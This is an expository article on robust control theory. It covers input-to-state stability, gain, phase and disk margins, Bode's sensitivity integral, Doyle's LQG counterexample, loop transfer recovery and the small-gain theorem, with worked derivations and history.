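# Input-to-state stability and robust control margins: guarantees graded by the size of a disturbance

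## What it means for a guarantee to be graded by the size of a disturbance

Control theory studies how to make a physical system, such as an aircraft, a motor or a chemical reactor, behave as intended by measuring what it does and acting on it. Its results are theorems about models, and every model leaves something out, such as a gust of wind, sensor noise or a trailer that makes a car heavier. Robust control is the branch that developed to address this problem, and input-to-state stability, a property that Eduardo Sontag introduced for nonlinear systems in 1989, addresses it too. Both bound how much worse a system can behave as a function of how far reality departs from the model.

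### The feedback loop

The plant is the system under control, and the controller is the device or program that computes the plant's input from measurements. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, describe feedback as a connection of two or more dynamical systems (systems whose behaviour changes over time) that influence each other. A plant and controller connected in this way form a closed loop, which becomes an open loop if the connection is cut.

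In cruise control, for example, a sensor reads the car's speed, the controller compares it with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the throttle, and the throttle changes the speed that the sensor reads next. Åström and Murray plot the response of one such loop to a commanded jump from 25 to 30 metres per second, for cars with masses from 1000 to 3000 kg. Whatever the mass, the car reaches the new speed within about five seconds. The controller does not need the car's mass as an input because it responds to the speed error, which already reflects the effect of the mass.

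Feedback can also do harm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because the loop amplifies its own output. Åström and Murray conclude that designers must keep a loop stable under perturbed dynamics as well as nominal ones. Nominal dynamics are those the design model assumes, with no disturbance and no model error.

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines its future behavior. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. Measuring the state as a deviation from the desired equilibrium is convenient because zero then means the system is at that equilibrium.

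The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state. Take a plant that drifts away from its target when left alone:

x' = px + u + w

Here x' is the rate of change of x, p is the plant's own growth rate (positive, so deviations grow), u is the input from the controller and w is an outside disturbance. Let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u = -kx, with k larger than p. The closed loop is then

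x' = -ax + w, with a = k - p.

With p = 1 and k = 2, the decay rate a is 1. If w is zero, x(t) = e^(-at)x(0), and any starting deviation decays to zero.

### The size of a signal

A disturbance is a signal with a value at each moment, so "small" needs a definition. A norm measures a signal's size as a single number. The peak norm, sup|w|, is the least upper bound of the signal's absolute value over all time. The energy norm, or 2-norm, is the square root of the integral of the signal's square. The two norms can give very different sizes for the same signal. For example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 that lasts forever has a peak norm of 0.1 and an infinite energy norm.

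The guarantee depends on how the disturbance's size is measured. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) gives an example with the transfer function 1/(10s + 1), which in the notation above is 10x' = -x + w. If the disturbance has a 2-norm of at most 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.4/√20, about 0.09. If only its peak is limited to 0.4, the disturbance can keep pushing in the same direction, and the output can come as close to 0.4 as one likes. The second bound is more than four times as large, for the same system and the same figure of 0.4.

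For the scalar example the peak norm is the natural one. The exact solution is

x(t) = e^(-at)x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(-a(t-s)) w(s) ds.

The first term is what remains of the starting deviation. The integral adds up all past disturbances, each discounted by its age. Replace w(s) by its peak and the integral comes to at most sup|w|·(1 - e^(-at))/a, which is less than sup|w|/a. Hence

|x(t)| ≤ e^(-at)|x(0)| + sup|w|/a.

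After the first term has faded, the state stays within sup|w|/a of its target. Halving the disturbance halves this bound. The factor 1/a cannot be made smaller, because under a constant w the state settles at exactly w/a.

This also holds beyond one dimension. Doyle and colleagues prove that for a stable linear system, the largest amplification from peak input to peak output equals the integral of the absolute impulse response (the output that follows a single brief, sharp input). In the example, the impulse response is e^(-at), whose integral is 1/a. For a state with many components, Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, bounds the size of the state by a decaying multiple of its starting size plus a constant times the peak of the input.

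### Guarantees that stop at their premise

Stability has a looser and a stricter meaning in this literature. Åström and Murray describe a stable closed loop as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors. The textbook definition of nominal stability, as given in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), is narrower and assumes that the disturbance is identically zero. Under this definition, an equilibrium is stable if a state that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the state also returns to it.

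A proof of nominal stability therefore assumes w = 0, which no real system satisfies, and it guarantees nothing when w is nonzero. This is not a problem for linear systems, because their nominal stability implies the bound above. Dashkovskiy (2025) states in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that a small input must keep the state of a stable system small if the system is linear, but not in general.

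An equation from Sontag's lecture makes the "no" concrete:

x' = -x + (x² + 1)w.

With w = 0, this system becomes x' = -x, the scalar example with a = 1. The two systems therefore behave identically when undisturbed and have the same nominal guarantee, including the rate of decay. Under a constant disturbance w = 1, the linear system settles at x = 1. In the nonlinear system, the rate of change becomes x² - x + 1, which never falls below 3/4, and a state that starts at zero reaches infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the nonlinear system's state grow without bound. If w(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), which starts at about 0.71, and the state starts at √2, substitution shows that x(t) = √(2t + 2) solves the equation.

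A graded guarantee is a proved bound on the loss of performance that depends on the size of the departure from the nominal case and falls to the nominal value as that size goes to zero. The bound need not be a linear function of that size. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) treat the gain of a nonlinear system as a function from input size to output size, and call a system "finite gain stable" only when the amplification never exceeds a constant factor. Input-to-state stability is a graded guarantee whose bound can be nonlinear and includes a decaying term for the starting state.

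### When the model itself is wrong

So far the equation was right and only w was unknown. Suppose now that the designer misjudged the plant, and that its true growth rate is p + d. The controller still applies u = -kx, and the closed loop becomes

x' = -(a - d)x + w.

As long as d is less than a, the earlier derivation goes through with a - d in place of a, and the factor on the disturbance is 1/(a - d). For a = 1:

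| Error d in the decay rate | True decay rate | Factor on sup\|w\| | Factor if the loss grew in a straight line (1 + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.99 |

The last column shows what an engineer would predict from experience with small errors. The prediction is somewhat optimistic at d = 0.5 and wrong by a factor of fifty at d = 0.99. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the plant's growth rate by less than five per cent, from 1.9 to 1.99, but makes the effect of every disturbance ten times as large. Recovery also slows. A starting deviation that nominally halves in 0.69 time units takes about 69 to halve at d = 0.99.

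At d = 1, the restoring force is gone and the equation becomes x' = w. A constant disturbance of 0.1 causes a deviation of 0.1 in the nominal loop, but here it moves the state by 0.1 per unit of time indefinitely. Beyond d = 1, the state grows exponentially from any non-zero starting value without any disturbance.

Model error has a graded guarantee here. The factor exceeds its nominal value by 1/(a - d) - 1/a, or d/(a(a - d)), which goes to zero with d. But the guarantee exists only when d is below a. The threshold a is the loop's robustness margin, the size of the smallest model error of the stated kind that makes the loop unstable.

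### Why a disturbance and a model error behave differently

Doyle and colleagues trace a designer's uncertainty to two sources, unpredictable inputs and unpredictable dynamics, and include both in one plant model, y = (P + Δ)u + n, where P is the nominal plant, u is the input, y is the output, n is noise and Δ is a perturbation of the plant. The noise is added to the output, while Δ multiplies the input. In a closed loop the controller computes u from y, so the error that Δ causes in y feeds back into the input that Δ multiplies.

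Their example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, then under construction, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments that a control system has to keep aligned. The disturbances are wind gusts, the changing direction of gravity as the telescope turns, and overnight changes in temperature. Separately, no model of how the segments, actuators and sensors move is perfectly precise. In a linear model, doubling the strength of a gust at most doubles the misalignment, but a large enough error in the modelled dynamics can make the mirror shake even without wind.

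In the scalar example, the size of the disturbance w doesn't depend on x, but model error adds a force d·x that is proportional to the deviation. If the model error is past the threshold, this force exceeds the correction. A graded bound on the deviation can therefore hold for outside disturbances of any size, but for model error it holds only up to the threshold.

The threshold applies only to errors that weaken the feedback. If d is negative, the plant drifts less than the designer believed, and the loop tolerates an error of any size. A guarantee that covers both signs must be based on the worse one. The bound that holds for disturbances of every size is a property of the linear equation. Real plants often have a threshold for disturbances too, as Sontag's nonlinear equation does. Doyle and colleagues mention a valve that can open no further than fully open. If the controller's push is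 similarly capped at 1 in the example with p = 1, a constant disturbance above 1 drives the state away from zero for good.

The two kinds of departure are easy to merge on paper. Schoellig and colleagues, whose subject is controllers built on models learned from data, collect model error and external disturbance in a single term w and assume that it stays within a bounded set. In the scalar example this means treating d·x + w as the disturbance. The bound from before then gives

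peak|x| ≤ |x(0)| + (d·peak|x| + sup|w|)/a,

with peak|x| on both sides. Solving for it yields (a|x(0)| + sup|w|)/(a - d), and only if d is less than a. So the threshold has survived the merger. It disappears from view only if one assumes from the start that d·x is bounded, which amounts to assuming that x is. On a limited region of states the assumption is sound, since d·x cannot exceed d times the region's radius, but then something else has to prove that the state never leaves the region.

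### Three questions for any robustness result

The mathematics varies widely between results in this field, but a user mainly needs to know the answers to the same three questions about each.

1. Which departures does the result cover? The scalar bound covers every disturbance with a finite peak, and one kind of model error, a constant mistake in the growth rate. It does not cover a delay in the controller or an actuator that lags behind its command.
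2. How large may they be? Here w may have any size, and d must stay below a.
3. How steeply does the loss grow? In proportion to w, with slope 1/(a - d), and in d without limit as the threshold comes near.

*Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023) teaches a procedure similar to this list. The designer first fixes the set of possible plants, then checks that the loop is stable for all of them, and then checks that it meets its performance specification for all of them. Both checks are pass or fail, so the procedure can succeed without answering the third question. In the scalar example with a = 1, the loop passes the stability check for every d up to 0.99, but at d = 0.99 its response to a disturbance is a hundred times the nominal one.

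## Gain and phase margins, and how optimal control lost them, 1932 to 1978

The bound for the scalar loop in the first section covers errors in the plant's growth rate, but not delays or lagging actuators. From the 1930s on, engineers learned to read a loop's tolerance of all these errors from a single curve. Optimal control, which dominated research from about 1960, computed the best controller for a given model, but for some fifteen years its theory did not address how wrong the model could be.

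### Nyquist's criterion

If we cut a linear feedback loop at the plant's input and inject a sine wave there, a sine wave of the same frequency returns to the cut once transients have died out. Its amplitude is different and it is shifted in time. The loop transfer function L = PK, the product of the plant's transfer function P and the controller's K, gives both changes. At s = jω, where j is the square root of -1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, the absolute value |L(jω)| is the amplification and the angle of L(jω) is the phase, the time shift in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. The values of L(jω) over all frequencies form the frequency response.

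Negative feedback subtracts the returning signal, so the critical value is L = -1. At this value, a wave returns inverted at its original size, the subtraction inverts it again, and the oscillation sustains itself without any input. Every closed-loop response has 1 + L in its denominator, which is zero when L = -1.

A feedback loop can be stable even if a wave comes back inverted and larger than it left. Harry Nyquist, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the correct test for stability in 1932. It uses the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs from minus to plus infinity. The closed loop is stable if and only if this curve circles the point -1 counterclockwise as many times as L has unstable poles. A pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite, and it is unstable if its real part is positive, which corresponds to exponential growth. (The path of s takes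 a small detour around any pole on the imaginary axis.) The proof uses the fact that 1 + L is the closed loop's characteristic polynomial divided by the open loop's. The number of times such a ratio winds around zero gives the difference between the numbers of unstable roots in its numerator and denominator, by a theorem of complex analysis.

The scalar loop with p = 1 and k = 2 has L = 2/(s - 1), with one unstable pole. Its Nyquist curve is a circle of radius 1 centred on -1, traced once counterclockwise. This one encirclement matches the one unstable pole, so the closed loop is stable, even though a signal at zero frequency comes back inverted and twice as large. Halving the gain shrinks the circle until it passes through -1, which is the threshold k = p obtained directly from the differential equation.

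### Gain, phase and delay margins

Margins measure how far the curve is from -1. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define them by multiplying L by a factor f, with f = 1 as the nominal case. For the gain margin, f is a positive real number, and the margin is given by the lower and upper limits on f between which the loop stays stable. For the phase margin, f has absolute value 1, so it only rotates the curve, and the margin is the smallest rotation that destabilizes the loop. The delay margin is the smallest added delay that destabilizes the loop. A delay of τ seconds leaves amplitudes unchanged and shifts the phase by ωτ radians.

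Take

L(s) = 2/(s(s + 1)(s + 2)).

At s = jω the denominator equals -3ω² + jω(2 - ω²). Its imaginary part vanishes at ω = √2, where the denominator is -6 and L is -1/3. The curve therefore crosses the negative real axis a third of the way from 0 to -1, so the gain margin is 3, or 9.5 decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor). The closed-loop polynomial gives the same limit. With gain g it is s³ + 3s² + 2s + 2g, whose roots all have negative real parts exactly when g lies between 0 and 3.

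The phase margin depends on the phase at the frequency where |L| = 1. With u = ω², this condition is u(1 + u)(4 + u) = 4, which holds at u = (√17 - 3)/2, or ω ≈ 0.75. The phase there is -90° - 36.8° - 20.5° ≈ -147.4°. A further 32.6° of lag would bring it to -180°, so the phase margin is about 33 degrees. Dividing this angle, 0.569 radians, by the frequency, 0.749 radians per second, gives a delay margin of 0.76 seconds.

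A delay margin depends on the speed of the loop. If every part of this loop ran ten times as fast, the gain and phase margins would stay the same, but the tolerated delay would fall to 0.076 seconds.

### The sensitivity peak

Each margin examines the curve at a crossing point. A single number that covers all frequencies comes from the sensitivity function,

S = 1/(1 + L),

which is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance added to the plant's output. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. Let M be the largest value of |S(jω)| over all frequencies. Since |1 + L| is the distance from the curve to -1, the curve never comes closer to -1 than 1/M.

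Both classical margins then have lower bounds. If the curve crosses the negative real axis at -1/g, with g greater than 1, its distance from -1 there is 1 - 1/g. This must be at least 1/M, so

g ≥ M/(M - 1).

A crossing to the left of -1 gives the limit on gain reduction in the same way: the loop tolerates any decrease down to the factor M/(M + 1). For the phase, consider a point where |L| = 1 and the curve is an angle φ short of -1. The chord between two points on the unit circle separated by φ has length 2 sin(φ/2), and setting this at least equal to 1/M gives

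φ ≥ 2 arcsin(1/(2M)).

In the worked loop, M is 2.31, reached at ω ≈ 0.93. The bounds guarantee a gain margin of at least 1.76 and a phase margin of at least 25 degrees. The true values are 3 and 33 degrees. The bounds are lower because the curve comes closest to -1 at a frequency between the two crossings, where neither classical margin is measured. Good gain and phase margins do not limit how large M can be.

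The peak M also gives a graded guarantee. M is the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, and 1/M is the distance to instability, so a loop that a small model error could destabilize already amplifies disturbances strongly at some frequency.

### Gain and phase errors together

Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues plot the measured frequency responses of many Seagate hard disk drives beside the simple model a designer would use. The curves agree up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a normalized frequency axis, and above that both gain and phase scatter. A phase margin of 45 degrees may be enough for a controller that acts only below that frequency but too small for one that acts above it.

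Doubling the gain in the worked loop is well within the gain margin of 3, but it reduces the phase margin from 33 degrees to about 11. The smallest combined error that makes the loop oscillate, in the measure defined below, raises the gain by 29 per cent and adds 24.7 degrees of lag at ω ≈ 0.88. Either change alone leaves the loop stable.

Seiler and colleagues give a more extreme example, a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1. Both margins look adequate, but the loop's Nyquist curve passes very close to -1. They argue that controllers designed by hand had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. An optimization program that searches a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors in gain and phase.

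A disk margin covers the combinations. In its symmetric form, the factor f ranges over the complex numbers

f = (2 + δ)/(2 - δ), with |δ| < α,

which fill a disk around 1. On the real axis the disk runs from (2 - α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 - α), so gain may rise or fall by the same factor. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk. It follows from one calculation: fL = -1 at some frequency exactly when (S - 1/2)δ = 1 there, so the smallest destabilizing δ has size

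α = 1/max|S(jω) - 1/2|.

For the worked loop, α is 0.505. The loop stays stable for gains from 0.60 to 1.68 alone, for phase shifts up to 28.4 degrees alone, and for every combination inside the disk. These limits are smaller than the classical gain margin of 3 and phase margin of 33 degrees, but the classical margins don't guarantee stability when gain and phase change together. Other disks are possible, including the one corresponding to M, which keeps the Nyquist curve out of a circle of radius 1/M around -1. M alone therefore also guarantees stability under simultaneous changes within its disk.

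The calculation also yields the worst f. Seiler and colleagues show how to build a stable linear filter that reproduces this f at the critical frequency, so an engineer can insert the filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation and see what the instability would look like.

### Bode's integral

Could a good enough controller make |S| small at every frequency? Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed that it cannot. If L falls off at high frequency at least as fast as 1/s², and the closed loop is stable, then

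∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of L's unstable poles).

Without unstable poles the right side is zero, so if feedback suppresses disturbances at some frequencies (ln|S| negative), it must amplify them at others. The worked loop suppresses disturbances below 0.58 radians per second and amplifies them above that frequency, by a factor of up to 2.31.

An unstable plant owes more. Suppose it has a single unstable pole p, and the hardware makes feedback ineffective above a frequency Ω, so that |S| is close to 1 there and adds almost nothing to the integral. Below Ω, ln|S| is at most ln M. The integral is then at most Ω ln M, which gives

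M ≥ e^(πp/Ω).

If the hardware works at frequencies up to ten times the plant's growth rate, this minimum is 1.37. If it reaches only twice the growth rate, the minimum is 4.8, and the bounds above guarantee at most a gain margin of 1.26 and a phase margin of 12 degrees. No controller can get below the minimum, so lowering it requires faster hardware or a plant that diverges more slowly.

### What flight-control specifications ask for

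Contracts came to specify margins, and a common requirement, according to Seiler and colleagues, is 6 decibels of gain in either direction (a factor of two) and 45 degrees of phase. According to the United States military specification for piloted aircraft, quoted by Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (1980), the margins have to absorb errors in the mathematical model, changes due to environment, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear, and maintenance crews' mistakes in calibration and adjustment. The requirement has persisted through several editions of the specification. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) superseded a version of June 1975 and refers designers of new aircraft to an industry standard, SAE-AS94900.

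The passage also prescribes testing an aircraft with several feedback paths by varying one path while holding the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that the main source of variation in flight, the change in the effectiveness of the control surfaces with speed and altitude, affects every path at once. They construct a system with two inputs and two states in which each loop, tested alone, tolerates any increase in gain. One of the plant's cross-couplings is 50 times as strong as its direct effects. The system reaches the edge of instability if 8 per cent of the first command leaks into the second with reversed sign, a change that testing one path at a time does not include.

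### What optimal control promised

A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller for a linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu, that minimizes the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future time. The matrix Q weights deviations and R weights control effort. If the controller can measure the whole state, the solution is u = -Kx, where K is a constant gain that a computer finds by solving a quadratic matrix equation called the Riccati equation. The method guarantees stability for the nominal plant and handles many inputs at once. In *Optimal Linear Control*, a Honeywell report to the US Office of Naval Research, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979) list other advantages, including automated design, but add that with few exceptions the benefits had not materialized. Practising engineers kept using frequency-response methods because their specifications were written in terms of margins and nobody could say which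 Q and R would meet them.

There was a link between the two traditions. Rudolf Kalman proved in 1964 that, for a plant with one input and a fully measured state, a stabilizing control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at all frequencies.

The scalar plant x' = px + u shows where the inequality comes from. With the cost qx² + u², the optimal gain is k = p + √(p² + q). Since L = k/(s - p),

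|1 + L(jω)|² = (ω² + p² + q)/(ω² + p²) = 1 + q/(ω² + p²),

which exceeds 1 by a term that comes from the price on deviations. In general, the Riccati equation produces an identity of the same form.

By Kalman's inequality, M is at most 1, and putting M = 1 into the earlier bounds gives the margins. The gain may fall to half its nominal value or rise without limit, and the phase may shift by up to 2 arcsin(1/2), or 60 degrees. These figures cannot be improved in general, because the loop with p = 1 and k = 2 loses stability at exactly half its gain and has a phase margin of exactly 60 degrees. That phase margin occurs at ω = √3 and corresponds to a delay of 0.60 seconds.

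Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to plants with several inputs and to some nonlinear and time-varying errors. The gains of all input channels can change at once by factors between one half and infinity, or their phases can all shift by up to 60 degrees, without making the system unstable. Optimality seemed to bring more robustness than the flight specifications required.

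But the theorem requires the control weighting matrix R to be diagonal. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a regulator with a non-diagonal R whose gain margin can be made arbitrarily small. The cost function also must not contain products of state and control, as Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design*. The guarantee covers gain changes in all channels or phase changes in all channels, but not every combination of the two within those limits.

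A further condition concerns physics. If M is at most 1, feedback never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, which Bode's integral forbids for a loop that falls off as 1/s² or faster. Optimal regulators escape because their L falls off only as 1/s. No hardware does that indefinitely, since actuators and sensors add lags of their own, and Lehtomaki and colleagues conclude that in a physical loop the minimum of |1 + L| must be below 1. Suppose the loop with L = 2/(s - 1) acquires an actuator that follows its command with a time constant τ, so that L becomes 2/((s - 1)(τs + 1)). The sensitivity peak then works out to

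M = (1 + τ)/(1 - τ).

A lag of τ = 0.1 raises the peak from 1 to 1.22 and reduces the phase margin from 60 to 50 degrees. A lag of 0.5 raises the peak to 3, and at τ = 1 the loop loses stability. Robustness therefore declines gradually with the lag up to a threshold, as it did with the error d in the first section. The 60 degrees are best read as a generous starting margin that neglected lags reduce.

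### Doyle's counterexample

Full measurement of the state is the condition that causes the most trouble. Few plants have a sensor for every state variable, so designers add a Kalman filter, a copy of the model that runs beside the plant and corrects its state estimates in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the noise is Gaussian with known intensity, the filter gives the best possible estimate, and feeding that estimate to the optimal regulator gives the best possible controller, called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. The filter and the regulator each have good margins by themselves, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract reads "There are none," showed that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

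The plant has two states, one input and one measurement:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂' = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The state matrix is A = [1 1; 0 1], and the input u enters only the second state. The disturbance w has intensity σ and enters both states equally, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

**The regulator.** For this plant the Riccati equation is three equations in three unknowns a, b and c:

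2a - b² + q = 0
a + 2b - bc + q = 0
2b + 2c - c² + q = 0

The optimal control is u = -(bx₁ + cx₂). Substituting b = c = f and a = 2f turns all three into f² = 4f + q, whose positive solution is

f = 2 + √(4 + q).

**The estimator.** The filter's equations have the same form with σ in place of q, and both of its correction gains equal

d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Writing e₁ and e₂ for the estimates of x₁ and x₂, the controller is

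e₁' = e₁ + e₂ + d(y - e₁)
e₂' = e₂ + u + d(y - e₁)
u = -f(e₁ + e₂).

**The error.** Let the true plant respond to the input with a gain m, so that x₂' = x₂ + mu + w, while the filter still assumes m = 1. Abbreviate s - 1 as z. The plant's transfer function is m/z². Eliminating e₁ and e₂ from the controller's equations gives

u = -df(2z + 1)/(z² + (d + f)z + df + d + f) · y,

and so the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

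z⁴ + (d + f)z³ + (df + d + f)z² + 2mdf·z + mdf.

At m = 1 it factors into (z² + fz + f)(z² + dz + d), where the first factor comes from the regulator and the second from the estimator. This separation property makes LQG design convenient, but it holds only when the filter's model is exact.

**The test.** Putting s - 1 back in place of z and collecting powers of s, m appears only in the last two coefficients. The coefficient of s is d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df, and the constant term is 1 + (1 - m)df. If all roots have negative real parts, all coefficients of the polynomial are positive. Stability therefore requires

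1 + (1 - m)df > 0 and d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df > 0.

The first condition sets an upper limit on the gain, m < 1 + 1/(df), and the second sets a lower limit, m > 1 - (d + f - 4)/(2df). As q and σ grow, so do d and f, and both limits approach 1.

With q = σ = 1000, d and f are each about 33.7 and df is about 1135. The upper limit on m is 1.00088, so a gain increase of 0.09% makes the loop unstable. The lower limit is 0.972, or 0.973 under the full stability test. If both states could be measured, the same regulator gain f would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.06.

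The Nyquist curve shows the same thing. At zero frequency L equals -df/(1 + df), or -0.9991, which is very close to the critical point at -1. The sensitivity there is 1 + df, so the loop multiplies a constant disturbance at the output by 1136. The loop is still optimal because the cost averages over the noise the designer specified, and w hardly excites the output at very low frequencies.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recomputed the case with the same weights for a controller that samples every tenth of a second. This controller tolerates gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and has a phase margin of 0.07 degrees. A controller they trained by reinforcement learning on the same plant was nearly as fragile.

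The example is partly contrived. The disturbance enters both states in a particular ratio, and with that ratio no choice of q and σ gives decent margins. Even as both go to zero, d and f approach 4 and the limits approach 0.875 and 1.0625. A designer who checked the margins would have rejected every one of these controllers. But one plant is enough to refute a general guarantee. The problem is also not limited to unstable plants, since Doyle adds that stable plants with arbitrarily small margins are easy to construct. The margins also shrink when the designer lowers the penalty on control or assumes more process noise, both of which engineers of the time used informally to make a design less sensitive.

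### What changed

Problems had appeared in applications before the proof. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified study in which an LQG controller for the Trident submarine made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by urging common sense in modifying designs from pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute both problems to neglect of stability margins, but this explanation fits the submarine only loosely. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a study of its depth-keeping controller in which one of two actuators reached its limit and the loop became unstable. A saturated actuator acts like a loss of gain, and even a full-state regulator doesn't guarantee stability when the gain falls below half its nominal value.

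The counterexample showed that an optimal controller still needs a separate robustness check. Each LQG loop has some positive margin, because a stable linear system remains stable under a sufficiently small change, but no single positive margin holds for all LQG loops. Doyle concluded that LQG designers, like their classical predecessors, must test the margins of each design.

According to Safonov and Fan, research began to shift from optimality to robustness in 1975 at a laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so Doyle's paper accelerated a movement that was already under way. Researchers presented margins for several loops at once at a 1978 conference session, and a workshop followed in 1979. Methods that make the tolerated model error part of the design problem, including H-infinity design, came soon afterwards.

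### Loop transfer recovery

The first reply kept the LQG machinery and changed what the designer tells it. Harvey and colleagues describe a procedure, later known as loop transfer recovery, that adds fictitious noise at the plant's input when computing the filter. The noise intensity Q₀ becomes

Q₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ,

where B is the matrix through which the control enters, V is any positive definite matrix and ρ is a tuning parameter. (Their report writes q for ρ.) As ρ grows, the margins of the loop with the filter approach those of the loop with full measurement. The filter comes to treat its predictions about the effect of the input as unreliable and relies more on the measurement.

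Doyle's plant shows how the recovery proceeds. With V = 1, the filter's two correction gains, which were both d, become

ℓ₁ = 2 + √(2√(1 + ρ²) + 2 + σ) and ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ - 1 + √(1 + ρ²),

and the upper limit on the input gain becomes 1 + √(1 + ρ²)/(fℓ₁). For q = σ = 1000:

| Fictitious noise ρ | Largest tolerated input gain m | Filter gain on x₁ | Filter gain on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0009 | 34 | 34 |
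| 100 | 1.08 | 37 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 1.52 | 57 | 1,056 |
| 10,000 | 3.02 | 147 | 10,146 |
| 100,000 | 7.59 | 450 | 100,449 |

Raising the original σ cannot do this, because it keeps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ equal, and the limit depends on ℓ₂ growing faster than ℓ₁. The fictitious noise enters only where the control enters, which is also where the gain error is.

The last column shows how much the filter amplifies measurement errors in its estimate of the rate of change of x₂. The filter that tolerates a threefold increase in gain multiplies them by about 10,000, about 300 times as much as the optimal filter does. Harvey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate, with ρ setting the balance. Full recovery also requires a plant with no zeros in the right half-plane, meaning no values of s with positive real part at which the plant's transfer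 function is zero. In the limit the controller cancels the plant's zeros, and cancelling a right half-plane zero would leave a growing signal inside the loop. Doyle's plant, 1/(s - 1)², has no zeros, but an aircraft that first sinks when the pilot commands a climb has one in the right half-plane, and for such a plant the procedure can recover the margins only in part.

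## The small-gain theorem and H-infinity control, 1966 to 1989

Loop transfer recovery adds robustness to a controller designed without it. In H-infinity control, the designer specifies the size of the model error from the start and looks for a controller that tolerates it. The method is based on the small-gain theorem, a result from the 1960s about two systems connected in a loop.

### Two gains whose product is less than one

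George Zames, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted conditions on the separate parts of a feedback loop that keep every signal in the loop bounded. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, did not start by assuming that the parts are linear or constant in time. In their textbook, Doyle and colleagues credit the resulting small-gain theorem to both Zames and Irwin Sandberg.

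Let G₁ and G₂ be two systems and write ‖u‖ₜ for the norm of a signal u up to time t. G₁ has gain g₁ if ‖G₁(u)‖ₜ ≤ g₁‖u‖ₜ for every input and every t, and G₂ likewise has gain g₂. Connect them in a loop with outside signals e₁ and e₂:

u₁ = e₁ - G₂(u₂) and u₂ = e₂ + G₁(u₁).

The theorem states that if g₁g₂ < 1, bounded outside signals produce bounded signals in the loop. The two gains give

‖u₁‖ₜ ≤ ‖e₁‖ₜ + g₂‖u₂‖ₜ and ‖u₂‖ₜ ≤ ‖e₂‖ₜ + g₁‖u₁‖ₜ.

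Inserting the second inequality into the first and collecting the terms in u₁ yields

‖u₁‖ₜ ≤ (‖e₁‖ₜ + g₂‖e₂‖ₜ)/(1 - g₁g₂),

and the bound for u₂ follows in the same way. Collecting terms means subtracting g₁g₂‖u₁‖ₜ from both sides, which makes sense only if this number is finite. That is why the proof cuts the signals off at time t. The final bound does not get worse as t grows, so it holds for all time.

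The scalar loop of the first section is a special case, in which the nominal loop has a gain of 1/a in the peak norm and the model error has a gain of |d|. The theorem then requires |d| < a.

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, because a gain does not capture sign or timing. With a = 1 and d = -5, the product of the gains is 5, so the theorem does not apply, although the loop decays six times as fast as the nominal one. Other theorems use this missing information. The passivity theorem, for example, concerns systems that never return more energy than they have taken in, and it can prove a loop stable however large the gains are. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) count both it and the small-gain theorem among the most important results on the stability of connected systems.

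### A machine-checked proof

In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Their version allows an additive constant in each gain inequality and gives explicit constants for the closed loop. Jasim and Veres (2017) had published an earlier formalisation in Isabelle, a different proof assistant.

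Textbook versions usually assume that the loop is well-posed, meaning that the loop equations have exactly one solution for each pair e₁, e₂. Doll and Shames remove this assumption by treating the loop as a relation, the set of all combinations of signals that satisfy the equations, and proving the bound for every member of the set. As they note, this observation goes back to Zames, and it made the formal proof much simpler.

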